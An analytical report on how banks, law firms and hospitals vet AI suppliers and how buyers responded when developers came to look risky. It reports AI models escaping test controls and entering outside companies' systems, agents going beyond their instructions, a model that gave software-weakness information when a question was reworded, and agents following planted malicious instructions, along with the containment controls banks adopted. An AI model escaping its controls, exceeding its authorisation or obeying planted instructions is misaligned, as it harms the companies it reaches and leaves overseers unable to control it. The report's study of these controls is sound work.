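The threat is weaker than the number of suppliers suggests, however. Each new supplier needs its own checks, so a bank has reason to approve only a few. Most of the world's largest banks seem to be choosing among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Customers can leave one that cuts back its safety work, but they have no comparable alternative if all three do. A bank that switches models may also still depend on the same cloud company, as it would if it got both Claude and another developer's model through Amazon.

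Mousavizadeh said that banks also increasingly want developers to send engineers into the bank to help build its systems. This probably gives the bank a better product, and it lets the developer's staff see up close what the bank needs. But it is also likely to make the systems harder to move to another developer's model.

Regulators have met this problem before with core processors, the companies that supply the software on which banks keep customers' accounts. A few companies dominate the business, and small banks can't easily avoid them. At about the same time as regulators proposed lighter checks on suppliers in general, three of them issued a statement signaling closer scrutiny of core processors. In effect, the regulators are applying pressure that the banks can't, and National Law Review describes the statement as a possible route to direct enforcement against the processors.

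Britain has the legal power to do something similar with AI. HM Treasury (2024) traces the idea to a 2021 warning by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a few suppliers could endanger financial stability. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury's first four designations covered the cloud companies, and it can add an AI developer whenever it judges that losing that developer would threaten the financial system. Designation would bring supervisors into direct contact with a developer, but their job would be to keep its service running for banks.

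## How law firms and hospitals check an AI supplier

A law firm has more freedom than a bank to decide how closely it checks an AI supplier, because no examiner visits to ask how it chose its software. Professional rules bind each lawyer personally, and the judges and disciplinary bodies who enforce them usually step in after something has gone wrong. But the firm puts its own name on every document that the supplier's AI helps write.

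### A lawyer's duties

The American Bar Association, a national organisation of lawyers, explained in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. According to the D.C. Bar, the opinion covers five areas, including competence, confidentiality and communication with clients. The opinion is advisory because each state sets the rules for its own lawyers. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version, partly because the state's Supreme Court wanted the guidance to cover AI agents.

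California lawyers must understand an AI tool's data sources and limits before they use it, and review them again when an update changes the model. They can't enter a client's confidential information into a tool that may put it at material risk unless the client gives informed consent. To judge the risk, they may need to read the terms of use and the privacy policy or bring in a security expert, because "generalized marketing assurances" aren't enough. Senior lawyers have to train and supervise everyone who uses the tools. Lawyers must check every citation before filing it with a court, and can't let an AI agent file documents by itself.

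A developer's reputation for safety doesn't satisfy any of these duties. A lawyer who picked the most trusted model without reading its terms would still be in breach.

Other states have mostly applied existing duties to AI tools. The Oregon State Bar answered "Yes, qualified" when it considered agents that interview prospective clients on a firm's website, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The Alabama bar's guidance also covers agents but creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). This approach is quick, but lawyers can't learn how to test a language model from a general duty of competence. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls some of the official advice incomplete,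 imprecise or incorrect.

### Invented citations

A chatbot can produce a correctly formatted citation to a judgment that doesn't exist. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). His database relies on people sending him cases, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers make these errors.

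Court penalties for careless use of AI vary widely. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A clerk had caught invented quotes in his draft, and the lawyer had asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. An Illinois court ordered a firm of about 440 lawyers to pay $50,000 and the partner who had used ChatGPT to pay another $10,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the firm had once required approval from its IT department and leadership before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the error, it only required lawyers to review the output carefully.

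The worst outcome was for a client, the defendant in a New York trademark case. Of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief, 14 did not exist, and he cited more fake ones after the court challenged him. Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a trial. In October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

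In all these cases the penalty fell on the lawyer, the firm or the client, and the company that made the model paid nothing. Failla said she did not oppose AI in legal research, only a lawyer who repeatedly refused to verify what he filed. British judges also hold lawyers responsible. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, where "UK" is an anonymised person, Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026) wrote that a supervisor who lets a junior's invented case through is likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who misses their own. Their tribunal now makes lawyers sign a statement that each case they cite exists, can be found and supports their argument.

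Invented citations are likely to be discovered, because the other side's lawyers have good reason to look them up. In the Illinois case, opposing counsel spotted one. In Klein and Leffler's reputation model, a high chance of discovery should give developers a strong reason to prevent the error. But lawyers have to check every citation whichever AI model wrote the brief, which weakens the developer's reward for preventing it.

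Suppose one model produces a fake citation once in every 1,000 citations and a better model does so once in every 10,000. The chance that a brief with 60 citations contains at least one fake falls from 5.8% to 0.6%. A firm that filed 500 such briefs a year without checking them would file about 29 with fake citations using the first model and three using the second. Three is still too many, so the firm has to read the cases either way. The better model is worth paying for mainly because people sometimes skip the check.

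Charlotin's data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, though they still make mistakes. Some of that advantage probably comes from features the legal software company adds, such as a search of real case law, so the developer of the underlying model may get little of the credit.

### Confidentiality depends on the contract

Attorney-client privilege stops an opponent from seeing confidential communications between a client and their lawyer. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Jed Rakoff had to decide whether this privilege covered about 31 documents that an executive had created with Claude. Prosecutors accused the executive of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he had used Claude to work out possible defence arguments. His lawyers had not told him to do so.

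Rakoff let the prosecutors read the documents. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the executive couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their questions and Claude's answers, trained Claude on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He left open what would have happened if the lawyers had told their client to use Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that he didn't decide whether a non-public tool or another company's privacy policy would have changed the result.

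Two other federal courts were more protective, according to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026). One of them, in Michigan, described AI platforms as "tools, not persons", Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports. The court was applying a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. A person can lose that protection by showing the material to an opponent, but the judge held that typing it into ChatGPT doesn't count as doing so.

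In Britain, Judge Lindsley and colleagues wrote that uploading client letters to an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege. They named Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool without these risks. ChatGPT isn't open source in the usual sense, and the barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, questions whether the judges understood the technology correctly. Copilot has also run largely on OpenAI's models, so the judges were partly comparing two ways of using the same developer's models.

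The difference lies in each product's terms. Many AI providers sell a public version and an enterprise version of the same tool, with very different rules on data (Goodwin, 2026). With enterprise versions, providers generally promise that the customer keeps ownership of its data and that they won't use it to train models for others. Anthropic is the developer best known for caution, but that reputation didn't help the executive, who had agreed to its consumer terms.

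### Who can say no

In a large firm, the partners responsible for risk and the technology staff who vet software get the first chance to veto a tool, and they can delay a popular one for a long time. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), the chief information officer of Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner said that lawyers were keen but that the firm's limited capacity for vetting, training and governance was slowing adoption.

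The firm's malpractice insurer, which pays when a client sues over bad work, can also influence the choice of AI supplier. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* treats cases invented by AI as a likely source of such claims. Legal AI Governance's *New York*, an anonymous online tracker, reports that many insurers now ask about AI tools when a firm renews its policy. This is thin evidence, and a firm may respond to an insurer's question by writing an AI policy without changing which model it buys.

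Clients have the most direct power over law firms because they can take their work elsewhere. Many large companies send their law firms written instructions, known as outside-counsel guidelines, on matters such as billing and staffing. These guidelines can also limit or forbid the use of AI, and California lawyers must obey such restrictions. In a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) and other senior legal staff, 82% expected their law firms to track and share the firms' use of AI, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026).

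Few clients seem to have followed this up. The Association of Corporate Counsel surveyed 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *In-House Lawyers' Use of Gen AI More Than Doubles in One Year* (2025). ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports that 59% didn't know whether their outside firms used generative AI on their work, and 80% neither required nor encouraged its use. Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real* puts outright bans at 1%, but reports that 39% of companies with revenue above $10 billion had written AI into official guidelines.

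Clients also disagree with one another. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report*, 40% of professionals had been told to use AI by some clients and not to use it by others. Norton Rose Fulbright's managing partner told Bloomberg Law that most clients expect AI, but that those in highly regulated sectors with very sensitive data have "different tolerances". A bank's caution can therefore affect an AI company both when the bank buys software and when it instructs its lawyers.

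### One firm chooses a product

A firm of 300 lawyers might want software for reviewing contracts. The product it likes best might send work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Harvey's does.

The firm's security staff start with the software company's contract and list of subprocessors. They want all three developers bound by the promise not to train on clients' documents, and they ask how long each one keeps the text. If one developer keeps it for 30 days and the others delete it at once, the firm can ask the software company to switch off that developer's model. The risk partners then go through the clients' guidelines. One client, a bank, requires written consent before the firm uses any AI on its files, so the product must be able to exclude those files.

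Next, a group of lawyers tries the product on old contracts and compares its output with what the firm found at the time. If the product includes an agent, the firm decides which folders the agent can open. The State Bar of California warns that a badly configured agent can disclose one client's information in another client's matter. The firm then signs for one year. Bloomberg Law reports that many firms prefer short contracts because better products keep appearing.

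The developers' reputations barely come up, and the firm may not know which model answered a question. If it came out that Anthropic or Google had skipped a safety test, the firm would probably ask the software company whether client data was affected, and keep using the software if it wasn't.

Reputation could still matter in a few situations. A client might name a developer in its guidelines, or a judge might single out a product, as the British judges did with ChatGPT. A firm that later had to justify its choice would rather not defend a developer with a bad reputation. Developers are also starting to sell directly to lawyers. Bloomberg Law mentions Anthropic's growing interest in legal tools, and a firm that bought one would have the developer as its supplier.

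### How many lawyers use AI, and what puts the others off

Nearly all large law firms have adopted AI tools made for legal work. All forty firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology used such tools in 2025. A separate survey of more than 700 lawyers found that 83% used AI at work and that competition was the main reason firms adopted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

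Thomson Reuters surveyed more than 1,500 professionals, including accountants and government staff, and got a much lower figure. Only 41% of those at law firms said their firm used generative AI as an organisation. Much of the gap comes from asking about the firm's use, since a lawyer may use ChatGPT at a firm that has never bought any AI. Firm size also matters, and Black (2026) notes that firms with ten or fewer lawyers made up 45% of the respondents in the legal part of the survey.

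The legal software company 8am asked more than 1,300 legal professionals what was slowing their firms down. According to the D.C. Bar, 46% cited data security as a significant barrier, 42% cited ethical issues and 39% cited distrust of the results. In the Thomson Reuters survey, people who thought AI shouldn't be part of their work gave accuracy as their main reason. Nearly all of these worries concern harm to the firm or its clients. Harm to outsiders comes closest to appearing in a general "ethical/legal/environmental" category, which ranked fifth in the Thomson Reuters list.

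The 8am survey also found that only 9% of firms actively enforced a written AI policy, and that more than half had given no training. Lawyers at such firms often use a developer's own chatbot directly. Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reports that 66% of legal professionals used ChatGPT. So the lawyers who deal most directly with a developer are probably among those who check it least, though they might be expected to care about its reputation.

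A firm can't check an AI tool if it doesn't know its staff are using it. In Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling*, 59% of British fee earners surveyed admitted using unapproved AI for client work. Access Legal, which polled 200 legal professionals, sells software to law firms, so it benefits when they worry about unapproved AI.

### Hospitals

A hospital has less choice than a law firm about its contract with an AI supplier. American health privacy law requires it to sign a "business associate agreement" with any supplier that handles identifiable patient records for it. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with the records and requires the supplier to report breaches. The supplier must get the same promises from its own subcontractors, so the duties also apply to an AI developer whose model is part of another company's medical product.

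The hospital then has to find out whether the product works on its own patients. Suppose a system that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, caught 85% of cases in its maker's trial but catches only 70% at a hospital with older patients. If the hospital treats 1,000 cases a year, the system misses 300 of them instead of 150. Unlike a lawyer checking a citation, a doctor has no quick way to check whether a patient without a warning is about to become ill, so hospitals need to test the system locally and keep measuring its results.

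The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began developing AI guidance in June 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring the guidance to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. They published the first part in September 2025. Its seven elements include governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*).

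Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance isn't binding and that its principles include risk and bias assessment. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the two organisations also plan detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme. Losing Joint Commission accreditation can threaten a hospital's income, so hospitals take the Commission's voluntary advice more seriously than most.

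Law firms, banks and hospitals could learn more about rare AI failures by sharing reports than any of them could alone. Suppose an AI tool makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 20,000 times a year would expect to see the error once in five years and might dismiss it as bad luck. If 500 such hospitals pooled their reports, they would see about 100 errors a year. That would narrow the gap between what developers and buyers know about the tool, provided that hospitals report the errors.

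### What each profession looks for

| Risk | Banks | Law firms | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Tests before launch, then monitoring | A lawyer checks each document | Tests on local patients, then monitoring |
| Leaked data | Contract terms and audits | Contract terms and client consent | A privacy contract required by law |
| Agents exceeding their authority | Limits on actions and a way to switch off | No court filing without a lawyer's review | Mostly left to the hospital's own governance |
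| Unfair treatment | Lending and consumer law | Advice to watch for bias | Risk and bias assessment |
| Strangers using the model to do harm | Not a topic of its own | Not covered | Not covered |

Law firms rely most on checking the finished work, so they are less demanding about the model itself than hospitals or banks. Hospitals have the strongest reason to question a developer's accuracy claims, because their staff can't correct every mistake in time. Banks check suppliers the most before signing a contract.

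The gap in the bottom row exists because lawyers owe duties to their clients and the court, and hospitals to their patients, but neither owes a duty to the victim of a cyberattack that someone else planned with the same model. A large company could still raise the subject in its outside-counsel guidelines, for example by telling its law firms not to use a developer it considered reckless. One such company might influence dozens of firms. But most of the in-house lawyers in the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey didn't yet know whether their outside law firms were using AI.

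## What happened to sales when AI suppliers came to look risky

Banks, law firms and hospitals can all find reasons to reject an AI supplier, but those reasons put pressure on a developer only if buyers act on them. Since 2023 several suppliers have come to look risky quite suddenly, some because of what their models did and some because a government called them dangerous. Customers could refuse the product, delay buying it, use it for fewer tasks, or switch suppliers. Companies rarely announce which they have chosen, so much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit, a stock-market filing and anonymous sources.

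### When banks blocked ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of the tool. Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo also set limits at about the same time. ChatGPT was then a consumer product, and OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into it. A banker who asked it to edit a memo about a merger might have disclosed a client's confidential information to an outside company.

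Record-keeping rules, as well as fear of leaks, may explain the limits. In September 2022 American regulators fined large financial firms about $1.8 billion because employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other private channels, where the firms kept no records. A chatbot looked like another such channel. JPMorgan described the limits as normal controls on outside software, not a response to an incident.

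The banks seem to have objected more to the product's terms than to OpenAI itself. In March 2023, Morgan Stanley announced that its financial advisers would use OpenAI's GPT-4 to search the bank's own research. That August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train on business customers' data. In 2024, JPMorgan began giving tens of thousands of employees an in-house assistant that ran on OpenAI's models.

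JPMorgan's refusal lasted about a year and a half, and the bank came back as a far bigger customer than its staff had been when they used the free or $20-a-month chatbot. The pressure still had an effect, because OpenAI had to offer better terms on data to win this kind of business.

### The Pentagon's label on Anthropic

The most detailed figures concern Anthropic, whose product hadn't failed. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

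On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The announcement did not change how reliable Claude was for a bank with no military business, so the episode is a fairly clean test of what happens when a supplier starts to look risky but its product stays the same. It is a less clean test for companies that also sell to the Pentagon, because they could have broken a contract by using Claude in the wrong place.

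Anthropic sued within a week of Hegseth's decision. Business Standard (2026) lists the main figures from Anthropic executives' court filings, and its report on the first hearing (Business Standard, 2026) adds several more.

| Customer | Response | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions, taken together | Disruption to their talks with Anthropic | About $180 million |
| One financial services company | Paused its talks | $50 million |
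| One customer | Paused its contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | Halved its contract | From $10 million to $5 million |
| A drug company | Asked to shorten its contract by 10 months | Not public |
| A partner working on a Food and Drug Administration project | Replaced Claude with a competitor's model | More than $100 million of expected sales |
| More than 100 business customers | Contacted Anthropic with their worries | Not public |

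The $50 million may be part of the $180 million. The financial technology company cited the "situation" with the Pentagon as its reason for not committing more money to Claude, so at least one cut has a clear cause. Most of the others were delays. The only change of supplier in the table was for work at a government agency, where the label mattered most.

Anthropic gave these figures to a court to support its request for an injunction, an order that would suspend the label while the case went on. To get one, a company has to show that waiting would cause it harm that money can't repair later. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive to collect the worst cases it could find, and it collected them in the first days, when customers knew least about what the label meant. The number of paused deals that later went ahead isn't public.

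One executive also wrote that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", while the company's lawyer told the judge that the harm could range from hundreds of millions to billions. Such a wide range suggests that the company could not yet measure the effect.

### Revenue kept growing

Anthropic's sales show no obvious damage. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express, 2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter, the first full one after the label, and $16.96 billion for the third. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $4.7 billion, and revenue more than doubled in the three months after customers told Anthropic how worried they were.

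The paused $15 million contract, the halved contract and the deals with financial institutions add up to $200 million. Even if Anthropic lost all of that, and all of it was due in 2026, the loss would be about 0.6% of the $33.3 billion the company took in from January to September. Existing customers as a group, including those that cut back or left, were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

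But growth this fast can hide a large loss of sales. Suppose the label cost Anthropic $1 billion of sales in the second quarter. Without it, revenue would have been $12.56 billion instead of $11.56 billion, and quarterly growth would have been 165% instead of 144%. Both rates are so high that an outsider couldn't tell from the accounts that any sales were missing.

A shortage of computing power may also have protected Anthropic from lost sales. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that, according to the company, demand exceeds its computing capacity. If a nervous bank postpones a purchase, a developer in that position can sell the same capacity to someone else and lose little.

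That protection could disappear. Observer puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion over ten years, and Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not customers use the capacity. If customers have left by the time the capacity arrives, the same loss of trust would hurt Anthropic far more than it did in 2026.

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in October, seven months after the Pentagon's label, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the label and the president's order, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Shareholders can sue a company that presents a loss it has already suffered as only a possibility, so the wording suggests that Anthropic hadn't identified a large loss, though there may have been one it couldn't trace.

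Little of Anthropic's revenue was directly at stake. Government contracts brought in less than 2% of it according to Financial Express, or less than 1% according to the earlier draft described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Companies that sell to governments routinely warn investors about losing those contracts, as SpaceX did. Anthropic also warned that commercial customers could come to share officials' opinion of it.

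Anthropic also named its own public statements as a cause. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic thinks its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment when it bids for government work. A developer that warns about AI's dangers can face a political risk that its quieter competitors don't, and cautious customers may count that against it.

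### The one buyer that left

The Pentagon did replace Anthropic, but slowly. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). In September its chief technology officer said that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest was expected to follow by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

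So even a buyer with a very large budget, a legal deadline and a political motive needed more than six months. Microsoft, which owns a stake in Anthropic, had told the court that some government suppliers might find no alternative to Anthropic's products. A bank would probably find a complete switch at least as hard and would have less reason to try.

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic had put too many limits on its model, and the courts have partly accepted that limits can count as a risk. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, threw out one version of the "supply chain risk" label. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally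 punished Anthropic for speaking out.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second version of the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, issued under a law with a broader definition. That law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a defence system might "fail to engage".

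Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to target threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until the court decides otherwise, government contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk.

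The clearest loss of a customer in any of these episodes followed Anthropic's refusal to remove a safeguard, which fits poorly with the commercial argument for being seen as safe. A presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that soldiers depend on. Developers that want military sales therefore have a reason to promise fewer limits.

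### Two models offline in June

The government interfered directly with Anthropic's commercial customers on 12 June, when a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched only that month. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone.

Press reports cited by Roytburg trace the order to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. The researchers had found that Fable would give information about software weaknesses if someone reworded the question, and Amazon took the result to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would provide the same information without any trick. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

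After the order labelled the models dangerous, many security professionals asked for access to be restored. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing Fable's ability as normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security company Veracode, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own programs. Taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. Security professionals weren't neutral, since they lose a tool when a model is withdrawn, but they also understood the danger better than most buyers would.

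Customers did have reason to fear another interruption. Zapier, which sells software for automating work, asked 500 American executives what would happen if their main AI supplier shut off its service tomorrow. According to ITPro, 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly. Customers can solve that problem by adding a second supplier, without dropping the first. Companies outside the United States have a stronger reason to leave altogether, because an order like this one is aimed at them. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers at home, though he said Europe had no real alternative.

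The sales figures can't isolate the effect. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which began just after the two models returned, but the 30-day storage rule, stronger competition from OpenAI and a summer dip may all have contributed.

The storage rule probably put off regulated buyers more than the shutdown did, since it lasted longer and conflicted with their own rules. But they could avoid it without leaving Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company exempted the newest version of Opus, its other leading model. A hospital or bank could therefore keep using Opus and skip Fable until Anthropic changed the system. Anthropic would have kept the customer and lost only any extra revenue from Fable.

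### Limits on agents after the July incidents

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the controls around a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. After the incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests, and blamed a badly configured test environment.

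These incidents harmed no banks, but several treated them as a warning. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) relies on anonymous banking and industry sources. One said the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. Several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to study how the models got around their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

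All the major American banks kept using agents, in areas such as wealth management and payments, but a number of them set tighter limits. The fuller text of the story in Hindustan Times describes these changes:

- Banks separate agents from critical systems and give them access to fewer others.
- They limit how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do.
- Passwords, activity records and security controls stay out of an agent's reach, so that it can't alter the evidence of what it did.
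- Staff record which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved.
- Banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backup methods for work such as loan processing and fraud detection.

Banks are studying how to detect when an agent starts using an employee's login. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said banks are also putting much more effort into monitoring agents after launch.

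The incidents may not be the only reason for the tighter limits. Some of these controls already existed, and supervisors had been asking banks about limits and shut-off methods since at least June. One source mentioned cost as a reason to limit how much work an agent does. Still, the sources tied the tighter limits to the incidents, and the remedies match what went wrong.

Limits like these can reduce a developer's revenue even if no customer leaves. Suppose a bank pays $5 for each hour an agent works and runs 1,000 six-hour jobs a month, for a monthly bill of $30,000. If it stops every job after two hours, the bill falls to $10,000. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by how much they used, so limits could shrink much of its income. Limits can also increase revenue, because a bank that trusts its kill switch may approve agents for work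 it would otherwise have kept from them.

The banks' time limits apply to their agents whichever company's model they run on, so the response didn't favour one developer over another, even though OpenAI's models caused the incident that worried the banks most. Once Anthropic had made its own disclosure, switching to it from OpenAI wouldn't have looked like much of a solution. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) presented the incidents as a reason for banks to stay vigilant while embracing the technology. A developer that had avoided such an incident would have gained little from this reaction, because its customers would have put the same time limits on agents running on its models.

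Banks were much stricter about their customers' own agents. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that by October JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside agents. If a customer gives an agent an account password and asks it to pay a bill, the bank has no reliable way to tell what the customer approved. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that some agents appear to have gone beyond their instructions, although the banks say they have seen no rogue agents and no hack that affected customers' money.

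This comes closest to a flat refusal, but the banks are blocking agents that consumers buy rather than declining to buy AI themselves. Developers still lose, because consumers have less reason to subscribe to an agent that can't pay bills. The block may be temporary. JPMorgan is exploring secure ways for customers to connect the services they choose. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, thinks limits are right until agents carry digital credentials that a bank can check.

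### Buyers who wanted the riskier model

Some buyers have sought out models that others call dangerous. Major banks took part in the early testing of the Mythos models that Anthropic had held back. According to Mills, the developers and the banks wanted to use the models to understand and prepare for cyberattacks.

If attackers are likely to get a similar model soon, a bank has good reason to want this one, so that it can find its own weaknesses first. Here the danger to outsiders increased demand, because the bank could use the same ability to defend itself. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, takes much the same attitude to AI in general. "You can't stop it," he said in October. "You just have to, like, manage the hell out of it."

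Banks might not accept Mythos in every role. The staff who want it to search for security holes in a test system could object strongly to putting it in charge of payments. Anthropic also chose who could test the model, so the early testing doesn't show how much banks would have paid for unrestricted access.

American companies' use of Chinese models is a better test of whether a low price outweighs perceived danger. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The next month Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba, for customer service, and called it very good, fast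 and cheap.

The two statements concern different models, so Airbnb wasn't ignoring a test of its own supplier. It could also reduce the most obvious risk, that customers' messages would reach China, because anyone can download Qwen and run it on American computers. Running a model locally doesn't make it better at resisting planted instructions, but a company can limit what a customer service agent is able to do. Airbnb also has no banking supervisor. When American examiners asked banks in October 2026 whether they used Chinese-developed models, the question alone would have made a bank's risk department hesitate to use them.

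Scandals over content did not stop the Pentagon from buying Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Within a week the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026, while several governments were investigating Grok over sexualised images of real people, Hegseth said the Pentagon would put it on its networks. A few weeks later, the Pentagon expelled a model that had more limits than Grok.

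Businesses were less eager. Microsoft first gave selected customers a preview of Grok 4 on its cloud service and opened it more widely only in late September 2025. But Grok never had many business customers to lose. By the end of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the business market, leaving 12% for all other developers combined. It's unclear from the evidence whether the scandals kept companies from trying Grok or whether companies were content with the suppliers they already had.

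### Delays and limits cost developers less than departures

Buyers who saw an AI supplier as risky have mostly delayed or limited their use of its products. When they have refused, they have usually rejected one product or one set of terms, and very few commercial buyers are known to have changed supplier over safety.

| What made the supplier look risky | What buyers mostly did | What made the response easier to end or soften |
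|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's consumer terms, 2023 | Refused the consumer version | A business version with better terms |
| The Pentagon's label on Anthropic | Businesses delayed, and the Pentagon switched | For businesses, a product that hadn't changed |
| The June export order | Lost access, then had reason to add a second supplier | The end of the order |
| Anthropic's 30-day storage rule | Held off from the newest models | Another Anthropic model, then a new design |
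| The July test incidents | Kept using agents, with tighter limits | The banks' own controls |
| Mythos's hacking ability | Asked for access | Not applicable |

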